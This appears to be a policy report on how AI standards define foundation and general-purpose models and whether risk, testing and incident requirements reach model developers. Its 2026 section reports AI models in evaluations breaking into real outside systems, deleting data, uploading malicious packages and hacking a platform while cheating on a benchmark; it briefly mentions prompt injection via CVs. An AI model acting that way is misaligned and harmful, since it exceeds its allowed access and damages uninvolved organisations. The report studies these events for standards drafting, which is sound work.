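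NIST used the term in its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It published the first draft in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. The guidance covers measuring misuse risk before release and protecting models from theft. A developer can apply both to a model that isn't yet part of any product, which is harder under the ISO/IEC draft's definition of an AI model. The recommendations are voluntary.

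The term also appears in the title of NIST SP 800-218A, a final publication on secure software development from July 2024. A drafter can still borrow the definition but should copy out its wording, because the order it comes from is no longer in force.

Barrett and colleagues took a looser approach. Their guidance, which adapts the NIST framework and the ISO/IEC standard on AI risk management, uses the umbrella term "GPAI/foundation models" for general-purpose, foundation, generative and frontier models. An earlier version referred mostly to general-purpose AI systems, but they changed the wording to reflect their focus on models. The broad term works for voluntary advice addressed primarily to developers of large, state-of-the-art models, but an auditor would need a clearer boundary.

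### ITU-T and ETSI

ITU-T, the standards arm of the United Nations' telecommunications agency, has published recommendations on foundation models, including one on benchmarks. Benchmark standards, such as Part 2 of the Chinese series, use the term mainly to identify which models their tests apply to.

ETSI is the third recognised European standards body, alongside CEN and CENELEC. Its standard EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for "AI models and systems", so unlike the JTC 21 drafts, it explicitly includes models as something to protect. The standard assigns duties by role, such as developer or system operator, and sets no threshold of training compute, so a developer can apply it without first deciding whether its model is a frontier model.

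### The Chinese and American terms compared

| Document | Entry for a broadly capable model | Threshold | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 41867 (China, 2022) | Apparently none | None | Nothing |
| GB/T 45288 (China, 2025) | "Large-scale model", though breadth isn't required | Generally at least 100 million parameters, in a note | Which tests to run |
| TC260's requirements (China, 2024) | "Foundation model" | None | Third-party models had to be on file |
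| GB/T 45654 (China, 2025) | None | None | A recommendation to disclose use of foundation models, with no definition |
| Compliance guidelines (Internet Society of China, 2025) | "General-purpose foundational model" | None | Compliance management and 49 listed obligations |
| Generative AI profile (NIST, 2024) | Explained in a footnote | None | Voluntary actions |
| Draft misuse guidance (NIST, 2024 and 2025) | "Dual-use foundation model" | Tens of billions of parameters, plus dangerous abilities | Voluntary recommendations |

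### National positions in ISO/IEC work

China, the United States and the EU have all published general aims for international standards, but none appears to have published a position on adding entries for foundation, general-purpose or frontier models to ISO/IEC 22989. National bodies' ballot comments in SC 42 are not public, so a national body could have proposed or opposed such an entry without outsiders knowing.

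The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), set a target for China to take part in more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. The guidelines treat large models as the main content of one layer of the AI industry, but the target doesn't commit China to promoting its own definition of them.

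In the United States, NIST's 2024 plan for global engagement on AI standards listed terminology among the subjects ready for standardisation. The EU has no vote in SC 42, where national bodies represent its member states. Its clearest statement on the subject is the Commission's instruction to JTC 21 to build on international terminology where that fits the AI Act. The instruction covers what Europe should adopt, not what the EU wants ISO and IEC to write.

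## Following a missing definition into later requirements

A missing definition limits a later standard only if a requirement would have used the term. To test this, a reader can add the missing entry and check whether it changes the effect of any "shall" sentence. Adding SC 42's planned entry for "foundation model" to the 2025 draft of EN 18286 changes no requirement, because the requirements concern AI systems and the companies that provide them. The Commission's request and the committee's choice of scope set that limit, so a better ISO/IEC 22989 would not have removed it.

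### The normative reference

A gap in ISO/IEC 22989 can most obviously reach other standards through a normative reference, like the one in ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the draft European adoption, reproduces the text of that standard, and Clause 2 lists "ISO/IEC 22989:2022". Because the reference is dated, SC 42's amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 will not add "foundation model" to the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 42001 unless SC 42 changes that standard too.

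Clause 3 probably refers to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989 without the amendment, because that is the only edition listed in clause 2, which gives the normative references. The wording is slightly ambiguous because clause 3 adopts the terms and definitions "given in ISO/IEC 22989" without a year. A reader could treat that as an undated reference, which would include the amendment.

The doubt has little practical effect, because ISO/IEC 42001's clauses on context and planning are about AI systems. For example, an organisation must consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and determine its own roles in relation to them. Those clauses don't mention foundation models, so defining the term wouldn't change what they require.

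A change to ISO/IEC 22989's descriptions of roles could matter more. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 lists roles such as AI developer, AI provider and data provider, and refers to ISO/IEC 22989 for the details. The note adds that an organisation's roles can determine which requirements apply to it and to what extent. A new role for companies that develop models for others to build on would help an auditor decide what such a company has to do, even if the vocabulary still had no entry for the models.

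ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on AI risk management, appears to cite the 2022 edition too. That standard offers guidance, so even an updated citation would change only its advice.

The European drafts don't have this link to ISO/IEC 22989. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft of the quality management standard, has no normative references. The risk management draft, prEN 18228, has one, to prEN 18229-1, the draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Both drafts state that "the following terms and definitions apply", which limits them to their own lists, so an ISO/IEC definition applies only if JTC 21 copies it into the draft.

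Definitions can also spread without a normative reference. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) describe two machine-readable vocabularies for recording AI risks, which they developed partly from ISO/IEC 22989. They have since merged both into the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group at the web standards body W3C maintains. Compliance software that uses this vocabulary could therefore inherit a gap in ISO/IEC 22989. But Golpayegani and colleagues say they concentrated on AI systems because the Act has a different risk management process for general-purpose AI models, so an ISO/IEC entry for foundation models would probably not have changed their decision.

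### What the requirements apply to

The scope clause is the best place to start, because a requirement can't apply to anything outside it. The 2025 quality management draft limits itself to AI systems both in that clause and in a definition, which describes the scope of a company's quality management system as a "set of AI system(s)" together with boundaries, such as the locations or departments it covers. A company that only develops models has no such set, so a new entry for models would have no effect until the drafters rewrote both the clause and the definition.

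JTC 21 took the limit on scope from the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, which covers only high-risk AI systems. The committee could have written a wider scope, but the extra requirements would have fallen outside the request, and following them would not have given companies a presumption of conformity.

Once something is within scope, vocabulary is less of an obstacle to identifying the object each requirement refers to. prEN 18228 defines a "test item" as a "work product to be tested" and gives a software component as an example. The language model inside a hiring tool is a software component, so a tester can already treat it as a test item. The quality management draft sets requirements for "components" and "suppliers" without defining either word, but readers can still follow them.

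### Who must act, and from when

A requirement in a voluntary standard binds whoever claims to conform to it. An auditor can fail the hiring-tool company for keeping poor records about its language model, but can't fail the model's developer. Defining "general-purpose AI model" in EN 18286 wouldn't change that. The law can bind both companies, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out that the provider of a system and the provider of its model can be different companies, each with its own obligations.

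The timing of a duty also depends on the system. Under the quality management draft, monitoring after release begins when each AI system goes on the market or into service, and lasts until nobody uses it. Other duties start much earlier, at a stage called inception, when the provider must determine the system's intended purpose. A developer training a model for other companies to use may have neither a system nor an intended purpose to start from.

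The definition of "life cycle" can include a model, because it covers the evolution of a system, product, project "or other human-made entity" from inception to retirement, and a model is human-made. The obstacle is that the requirements apply the term to AI systems.

As a result, the same training run can fall inside or outside the standard depending on what the company plans to build. If a company trains a model for its own hiring tool, the training is part of the tool's development, and the draft's rules on design, data and testing apply. If another company trains an identical model and sells access to it, the training isn't part of any AI system's life cycle until someone builds a product on the model. By then the developer has made the choices about training data and security.

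### What Annex ZA adds

A company that follows every clause of a harmonised standard is presumed to conform only with the articles listed in Annex ZA, so it may not get the legal benefit it expects.

The annex in the 2025 draft links clause 9.2, on suppliers, only to Article 17(1)(l) of the Act, on managing resources and securing supply. The annex has no row for Article 25, which governs what suppliers owe to the provider of a high-risk system. If the hiring-tool company followed clause 9.2, it would be presumed to manage its supply chain properly, but not to have an adequate agreement with the model's developer.

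In another row, the presumption for risk management applies only if the company also uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. Until JTC 21 finishes prEN 18228 and the Commission cites it, the company has to show that compliance in some other way.

A new term entry would not add a row to the annex. To add one, JTC 21 would need a requirement that matches an article of the Act, and the Commission would have to accept the match when it cites the standard.

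### A hiring tool built on another company's model

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool uses another company's general-purpose model through a cloud service. CEN-CENELEC gives hiring as an example of a high-risk use, so the company selling the tool will need a quality management system under Article 17.

The 2025 draft treats the model as an externally supplied component. Under clause 9.2, the company must:

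- document procedures to ensure that the model conforms to its specifications and to legal requirements
- set criteria for choosing suppliers, in proportion to the tool's risk
- monitor and re-evaluate the supplier, and keep records of this
- decide what checks the model needs before the company accepts it, and record the results
- ensure that the model stays "within the control of its quality management system"

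The last duty is the hardest, because the developer can update or withdraw the model at any time. If the cloud service allows it, the company can keep using a fixed version. It can also repeat its acceptance tests whenever the version changes. The draft doesn't specify these measures, but an auditor would probably accept them, since clause 9.2 leaves the company to define its own controls. The clause on changes also requires the company to review planned and unintended changes to its AI systems, which would include a new version of the model.

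None of these duties depends on a definition of "general-purpose AI model", and they apply equally to a small text classifier from another supplier. The category would be useful only if the committee wanted stricter rules for broad models, such as a full retest after every update.

The draft mentions recruitment only once, in an example that calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing a system to manage or recruit them. But the example belongs to a sentence that only recommends that providers consider consultation, so a company could consider it, decide against it, and still conform.

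#### What the company can only ask for

Under clause 9.2.4, the company "should" communicate its requirements to suppliers. These can cover the supplier's quality management, security practices, known vulnerabilities and disclosure of future ones, and checks that the company plans to make at the supplier's premises. This is a recommendation, so the company doesn't have to send the requirements, and nothing in the standard makes the developer agree to them. A developer with thousands of customers is unlikely to let each of them inspect its premises.

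The AI Act gives the company more leverage. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

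Because of this exception, what the hiring-tool company can demand from a model's developer depends on whether the model is general-purpose under the Act. If the company uses the 8 billion parameter language model from the earlier examples, the developer has to enter into an agreement with it even if the model is open source. The developer of the open-source model with 1 billion parameters probably doesn't have to, because that model is unlikely to be general-purpose. The Act already defines the term, so EN 18286 doesn't need to for this purpose, but the company has to apply the Act's definition itself.

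Article 25 is in the same part of the Act as the quality management duty, so for hiring tools it should also apply from 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't list the information that suppliers must provide. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, may recommend voluntary template contract terms.

Schnurr notes that a company using a model through a cloud service may have a contract with the cloud provider and none with the model's developer. The quality management draft has no entry for "supplier", so the company has to decide whether its supplier is the cloud provider, the developer or both. Treating both as suppliers is safest, because the cloud provider controls access and hosting, while only the developer knows how it trained the model.

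Schnurr also warns that developers may stop offering models for high-risk uses if their duties seem uncertain or excessive. This is a prediction, and the project behind the paper received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells access to AI models. The risk is still plausible for a small hiring-tool company, because a developer might earn less from that customer than it would spend negotiating an agreement.

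The developer may already have much of the information the company wants. The documentation form in the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* separates what a developer gives to companies that build on its model from what it gives to authorities. The AI Office can request the information meant for authorities, for example to help check a high-risk system built on another developer's model. A regulator assessing the hiring tool could therefore learn things about the model that the hiring-tool company doesn't receive.

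The duties can also fall on an employer. Schnurr thinks that using a general chatbot to rank applicants would probably change the system's intended purpose and make the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would then generally have to cooperate and supply the necessary information.

#### What nobody has to do

Clause 9.2 doesn't require anyone to test the base model for abilities unrelated to hiring. If the model can write code to break into computer networks, the company has to examine that ability only if it affects the tool's own risks, for instance because applicants could foreseeably use it through the tool. The clause also doesn't require the developer to protect its own copy of the model from theft or to report an accident during training.

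Under the AI Act, a developer has such duties if its model has systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter must adopt a framework before release that sets out what triggers an evaluation, which risks they look for and how they will reduce them. They must also keep assessing the model throughout its life.

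The 8 billion parameter model is well below the systemic risk threshold, so unless the Commission designates it, neither the developer nor the hiring-tool company has a duty under the Act to test it for dangerous abilities. A definition in EN 18286 wouldn't create that duty. A requirements standard could also require the testing, but only if it covered models like this one and their developers adopted it.

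#### Checking the published standard

The clause numbers and wording in this case come from the October 2025 draft. The committee changed the scope before publication, and the catalogue entry from iTeh Standards shows that it also removed "improvement" from the list of what the standard covers.

A company that plans to rely on EN 18286:2026 should therefore check whether clause 9.2 still treats models as ordinary components and whether communicating requirements to suppliers is still only a recommendation. It should also check whether the published Annex ZA has a row on Article 25, because such a row could give it a presumption of conformity for its dealings with the model's developer.

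### Four example requirements

A drafter can test whether a vocabulary is adequate by writing a requirement first and then looking up each of its terms. For example, a drafter who wants to protect a model's weights (its parameters) can start with the entry for "training" in the 2025 quality management draft, which refers to the "parameters of a machine learning model". The requirement could read: "The provider shall protect the parameters of a machine learning model from theft during training."

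That sentence needs no new definition, but it covers far too many models. Under the draft, even the line y = 3 + 7x is a machine learning model, so a company would have to guard the numbers 3 and 7 as carefully as the weights of a large language model. To limit the duty to models worth stealing, drafters need a category that the draft lacks, such as "general-purpose AI model".

A duty to report incidents during training raises a different problem, because the definition of a "serious incident" leaves out some dangerous events. Both European drafts define the term as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to certain harms, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model still in training escapes its test environment and destroys another company's data, the definition could apply, since the harm may be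 serious enough and the model and its test software arguably form an AI system. The definition leaves out theft of the model's weights, because the theft doesn't itself cause any of the listed harms, however dangerous the model is. It also leaves out near misses, such as an escape that staff stop in time.

The reporting deadlines fit systems in use better than models in training. The provider has two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. But it reports only once it has established a link between the system and the harm, or considers one reasonably plausible. A standard for model developers would need to start the deadline from a different event when an incident has not yet hurt anyone, such as the discovery of a theft.

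The table applies the same check to all four examples, using the terms in both European drafts.

| Example requirement | Useful existing terms | Can they carry it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the hiring tool for accuracy | AI system, intended purpose, performance, provider | Yes. The 2025 draft already requires test plans with limits for acceptable results | Nothing |
| Test the base model for dangerous abilities | Test item, machine learning model | Partly. They can name the model but not what to look for | A description of the abilities, and a scope that includes model developers |
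| Secure the model's weights | Machine learning model, training | Yes, but they also cover trivial models | A category that leaves out trivial models, and a scope that includes model developers |
| Report an incident during training | Serious incident, AI system | Only if it causes one of the listed harms and the test setup counts as an AI system | A term that covers thefts and near misses, and a scope that includes model developers |

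## Whether risk is attached to a model's capabilities or to its intended purpose

The draft European risk management standard, prEN 18228, starts from what a provider intends its AI system to do and how people are likely to misuse it. This approach covers more of the risk from a model's capabilities than it first appears to, as long as the model is part of a product that someone plans to sell or use. It works badly for a model that is not yet part of a product. This became a practical problem in 2026, when models under test broke into the systems of real companies.

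### Three definitions of risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation applying the standard, and the effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC 23894 uses this definition, and ISO/IEC 42001 shortens it to "effect of uncertainty".

If a customer used the travel company's booking assistant to break into a hospital's network, the company would count the lawsuits and lost bookings under the ISO 31000 definition of risk. It would count harm to the hospital's patients only to the extent that the harm affected the company, unless protecting strangers was one of its objectives.

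Nannini and colleagues consider this the deeper reason why ISO/IEC 42001 can't replace the European quality management standard, since ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation and the European standard manages risk to people outside it. This contrast is slightly too sharp, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a separate assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and societies. However, that assessment is also about the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse.

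prEN 18228 uses the product-safety definition, in which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. CEN-CENELEC took the wording from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which helps committees write safety standards, and the draft's scope excludes "risk faced by organizations". Harm means damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights.

JTC 21 removed damage to property and the environment from Guide 51's definition of harm. Such damage now counts only when it can lead to harm to health or interference with rights. An attack that delays treatment at a hospital therefore counts as harm. The theft of patient records also counts, even if nobody ever uses them, because a note explains that interference with a right doesn't require actual detriment. The theft of a manufacturer's designs probably doesn't count, though a lawyer might invoke the right to property. A model could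 therefore cost companies a great deal of money without creating much risk under this definition.

The change also made the draft inconsistent. Its definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm" to property but refers to the definition of harm, which no longer covers property.

Neither definition mentions what a model can do, but the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the abilities of the most capable models.

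| Where the definition applies | What risk is | Whose losses count | Where the analysis starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 | The effect of uncertainty, in ISO 31000 "on objectives" | The organisation's | The organisation's objectives and circumstances |
| prEN 18228 | The probability and severity of harm | Those of people whose health, safety or rights are at stake | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse |
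| AI Act, systemic risk | A risk specific to high-impact capabilities | Those of the EU market and the public | The model's capabilities |

The product-safety definition of risk can cover a model's capabilities. prEN 18228 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", which includes the ability to break into networks, whatever the provider intends. Whether the analysis starts from capabilities or from intended purpose matters more than how risk is defined.

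### Starting from the intended purpose

The clause on identifying risks in CEN-CENELEC's draft has four parts, in this order:

1. The intended purpose of the AI system
2. Its reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. Its characteristics related to risks
4. Hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations

After that, the provider estimates and evaluates the risks, tests the system and controls the risks it has found. It then decides whether the system is suitable for the market "for its intended purpose".

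This order suits the hiring tool because the tool has one purpose, and a small team could list its likely misuses in a day or two. For example, an employer might use it to choose whom to dismiss, or an applicant might hide instructions to the model in a CV. The team can then test each case.

Suppose 2,000 companies each build one product on the same model, and each product has one intended purpose and ten foreseeable misuses. That makes 22,000 uses to examine. Many of the misuses would be the same, and hacking could be among them for every product. A single test of the model's hacking ability would inform all 2,000 analyses, but the draft doesn't make any specific party responsible for running it.

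Separate analyses can also hide the total. Say each company correctly estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone will carry out a serious attack with its product. Each might reasonably accept that risk. If the products fail independently, the chance of at least one attack in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2000 ≈ 0.18

An 18% chance every year is much harder to accept. In practice, the products share a model, so a trick that gets around the safeguards in one could work in many. Attacks would then come in clusters, and bad years would be fewer but worse. Whether or not attacks cluster, no single company's risk file would show the problem.

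Others have noticed that general-purpose AI fits poorly into product-safety standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, analyzed standards for the AI Act and treated general-purpose AI as a separate challenge, alongside risk assessment and risk mitigation. Nannini and colleagues write that a company whose platform has no fixed use can either restrict the platform's purpose, both by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger.

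One argument for keeping capability levels out of a general standard is Bisconti and Galisai's point that no single threshold works across sectors, since an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. This is convincing for accuracy, but less so for hacking. A model that can break into a network has that ability whether it runs in a shop's chatbot or a hospital's records system, even if the chance of someone gaining access to that ability differs.

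### The same requirement, drafted twice

A committee that wants developers to test for hacking ability before release could write the requirement for an AI system with an intended purpose:

> Before placing the AI system on the market or putting it into service, the provider shall test whether reasonably foreseeable misuse of the system can help a person gain unauthorised access to computer networks. The provider shall not place the system on the market or put it into service while the residual risk exceeds its risk acceptability criteria.

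It could also write it for a model above a capability level:

> If an AI model reaches level L on the screening test, the developer shall test whether it can break into the reference networks before anyone outside the test team uses it. The developer shall run this test in an isolated environment with the model's safeguards switched off. If the model succeeds in any of N attempts, the developer shall restrict access to it until an independent assessor has checked the controls.

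A developer can't know that a model is above a given level of hacking ability until it has tested the model, so it can't use that level to decide which models to test. A screening test that takes few resources, or a compute threshold, selects the models that need the more demanding test.

| | AI system with an intended purpose | Model above a capability level |
|---|---|---|
| Who must test | The provider of each product | The developer of the model |
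| When | Before the product goes on the market or into service | Before anyone outside the test team uses the model |
| What the test covers | The product, with its safeguards | The model, without safeguards |
| What counts as failing | A remaining risk above the provider's own criteria | One success in N attempts |
| Result for the travel assistant | Passes if its restrictions hold | The company has no duty, but the developer may fail |

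The first version needs no new terms, because prEN 18228 already defines or explains nearly everything in it. It is also realistic for the travel company, which can pass the first test with a good filter but couldn't carry out the second, because it has no access to the model without its safeguards. The filter doesn't carry over to the next company that uses the model.

Barrett and colleagues offer a reason to assign the model test to the developer. In their guidance, an organisation takes on the risk tasks for which it has substantially more information or ability than others in the supply chain. They also tie the main checks to decisions on whether to start the next major stage of development or investment. A developer that tested at these points could find a dangerous ability during training, earlier than either draft requires.

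A test can miss an ability if the number of attempts, N, is too small. If a model succeeds once in every 20 attempts on average, a test with ten attempts will miss the ability about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). The developer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker can keep trying, so a test with few attempts would pass models that it shouldn't.

The second version has drawbacks too. A security company might build a model to break into its clients' networks with their permission, and that model would fail for doing what it was built to do. The first version handles this case better because it counts only unauthorised access against the product. The second version also depends on a test that different laboratories can repeat with similar results, and Bisconti and Galisai consider such tests inherently difficult to write for language models.

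### What happened in 2026

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and used a programme called Project Glasswing to limit access to it. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, Anthropic gave a few major technology companies access in order to reduce the risks of broad access.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls Mythos Preview a "general-purpose language model" and reports that it found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Its developer held the model back because of this one capability, even though it had thousands of harmless uses.

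The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit flaws. It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was also ahead of the trend in finding flaws, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

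The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, argues that frontier capabilities remain on trend. That dispute matters less for a standard than the level the model had reached. The forum agrees that general-purpose models now perform extraordinarily well on these tasks. An index like Epoch's could also help a committee set level L, though the committee would have to update it often.

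#### Harm during testing

A second set of events shows that the harm can come before any sale. Anthropic, in an assessment published in September 2026, described four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
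- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to unrelated organisations, and stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

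All four happened in evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before release, which the same outside partner had built. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that protect released versions, as is standard in such tests.

Anthropic reported on 30 July that it had found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. The fourth dated from January but became known only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. A duty to report incidents during development would therefore have helped little in the January case without a duty to look for them.

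Ability alone doesn't explain these incidents. Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. It also found that the models had been reckless and misread evidence that their targets were real. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

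Mythos 5.1 is presumably no less capable than Mythos 5, so the drop probably reflects a difference in behaviour. A capability level is a sensible trigger for closer attention, but two models at the same level can pose very different levels of risk. The second drafted requirement measures only what a model can do, so it would not detect this difference.

The first drafted requirement wouldn't have covered the incidents, because nobody misused a product. The second would have covered them if the models had reached level L, but mainly because of its wording on isolation. Without that wording, it would have required the kind of test that went wrong.

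Even an isolation rule for developers would not cover other testers. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

More than one company has had this problem. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported in late July that its GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The unreleased model had no customers and possibly no intended purpose beyond research.

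### How far the existing text reaches

prEN 18228 can deal with some of this without mentioning capabilities, and the case for it is better than critics of purpose-based standards tend to allow.

Foreseeable misuse is the most useful concept. According to a note in the draft, misuse can be intentional, so an attacker's behaviour counts as well as a careless user's. The EU AI Act's *Recital 65* ties foreseeable misuse to "readily predictable human behaviour" in light of a system's specific characteristics. If a product contains a model known to be good at hacking, some users will predictably try to hack with it, and after April 2026 a provider would struggle to argue otherwise. Barrett and colleagues apply the concept directly to models, so it doesn't require a finished product. One of their examples is help in making cyber weapons.

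Providers may also find it hard to keep a system's intended purpose narrow. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the purpose of a broadly marketed system includes any high-risk uses that the provider hasn't excluded, especially where the system's capabilities make them foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service doesn't help if the marketing contradicts the exclusion.

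The guidelines are a non-binding draft, but they could indirectly bring hacking into the Act's risk management process, even though hacking isn't itself one of the Act's high-risk uses. If a general chatbot becomes high-risk because its provider is taken to intend it for hiring, the whole process applies to it, including the parts that cover hacking as a foreseeable misuse.

Clause 6.2.3 covers the system's characteristics related to risks, so dangerous abilities fit most naturally there. Nannini and colleagues, working from January 2026 drafts, report that the provider has to take into account the system's autonomy and its adaptiveness during operation. Both are properties of the system, whatever its purpose. The clause takes up about two pages of the May draft, so it probably lists other characteristics too. A provider could reasonably include the underlying model's hacking ability here.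 Whether an auditor could insist on it depends on the clause's exact wording, so anyone relying on this argument would need to check it.

The definition of testing is also wide enough to include finding unexpected abilities, since these are properties and the definition covers the "discovery and evaluation of properties" of whatever someone tests. The draft's life-cycle duties start before release, and its clause 12 covers both pre-market and post-market activities. In-house use can also count as putting a system into service. CEN-CENELEC's quality management draft gives the example of a system that a company develops and deploys internally.

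These provisions reach some situations much better than others:

| Situation | Does prEN 18228 reach it? |
|---|---|
| A customer hacks with a high-risk product | Yes, as foreseeable misuse |
| A customer hacks with the travel assistant | Only if the company chooses to follow the standard, since the Act's risk management duty covers high-risk systems |
| A developer's staff in the EU use an unreleased model for their own work | Partly, if the model is in an AI system with an intended purpose |
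| A product breaks into outside systems during a test before release | Arguably, because the test is in the pre-market stage |
| A model with no planned product does the same | Probably not |

The fourth row is uncertain because the definitions assume that somebody is using the system. Misuse has to result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A model that reaches the internet by mistake might fit the latter. But people count as "affected" only if the system harms them through its intended use or foreseeable misuse. If a model deleted a company's records during a test, the company would have to argue that the test was an intended use or a foreseeable misuse.

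The obstacle in the last row is the lack of a product, since a research model that will never go on the market or into service has no pre-market stage. Even if the model and its test software count as an AI system, the provider has no intended purpose to start the analysis from. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't clearly fill this gap either, because under *Recital 97* the providers' duties apply once the model is on the market.

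Even where the draft applies, the provider decides what counts as failing. Its choice is limited, because the criteria must be objective and the draft defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society". Two providers could still test the same model, get the same result and reach opposite decisions while both conforming to the standard.

Some of this could change before CEN-CENELEC's draft is published, which a catalogue entry forecasts for 30 March 2027. In Germany, the public could comment on the draft until 11 November 2026. A comment could ask for clause 6.2.3 to name dangerous abilities. That change would improve the second-best cases in the table, but covering a research model with no product would require changing the draft's scope.

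## Writing requirements without a shared definition

A committee can write requirements for highly capable models without an entry for them in ISO/IEC 22989. It can define the term in its own standard, or write requirements for organisations that apply whatever kind of AI they develop. A law can also define the category and leave the details to a code or standard. Published documents already take each of these approaches. All have drawbacks, but only some result from the lack of a shared definition.

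### Terms defined inside the standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) has no normative references. It defines 19 terms and lists ISO/IEC 22989 only as a document that may be useful. Its definition of "AI system" repeats the ISO/IEC one, and it has no entry for "AI model", "foundation model" or "general-purpose AI model".

The standard still places several duties on the developers of models. They must:

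- test every model they release to system operators or end users, as part of a security assessment
- protect model weights in proportion to the risk, where the weights could be confidential
- publish cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) for the model components they share, so that recipients can check them
- manage the security risks of models with "superfluous functionalities"

EN 304 223 defines "developers" as any businesses, organisations or individuals that create or adapt an AI model or system. A company that only releases models therefore has duties under this standard, but almost none under the JTC 21 drafts.

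The duty on superfluous functionalities comes closest to covering risks that depend on a model's capabilities. ETSI gives the example of a product that needs only one type of data but uses a model that can handle several. The travel assistant seems to fit too, because it doesn't need to write attack code to find flights. The travel company created the system, so it counts as a developer and would have to manage the risk, perhaps by blocking requests for code. But the standard is meant to protect AI systems. The company could argue that a customer using the assistant to attack a hospital is not a security risk in the standard's sense, because the assistant itself isn't under attack.

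The testing duty has a similar weakness because the standard doesn't list the abilities that a security assessment must cover. A model that resists tampering could pass even if it is excellent at breaking into other people's networks. Defining "frontier model" wouldn't change that unless the drafters also named the abilities to test.

The testing duty is the same for a small fraud classifier and the largest language model on the market, so ETSI had to keep it light enough for both. With a defined class of highly capable models, the committee could have added stricter tests for that class alone.

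EN 304 223 also requires dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical controls that keep them separate. Similar isolation failed in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, but the provision doesn't mention evaluation.

#### Errors and clashes in local definitions

A committee that writes its own definitions can introduce errors. EN 304 223 defines "training" as exposing a model to "labelled data", although large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. Its separate entry for "model training" is not limited to labelled data. The standard also requires developers to secure their "training and processing pipelines". A sensible reader would apply the broader meaning to this requirement, but a literal reading would exclude most of a language model's training.

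The same ETSI committee published *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026) a month later. That report defines generative AI as "deep-learning models" that can produce high-quality content, whereas EN 304 223 gives it as an example of a system. The report also defines agentic AI as "small, specialized pieces of software", which poorly describes an agent that runs on a large general-purpose model. The report contains no requirements, so these definitions do little harm unless someone copies them into a standard that contains requirements.

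### SC 42's generative AI projects

SC 42 is working on a testing standard, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, which Singapore proposed, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. The proposal takes its general terminology from ISO/IEC 22989 and that standard's generative AI amendment, but it uses its own category, "prompt-based text-to-text AI systems that utilize generative AI", for the systems it covers. This category includes chatbots of any size but not image generators.

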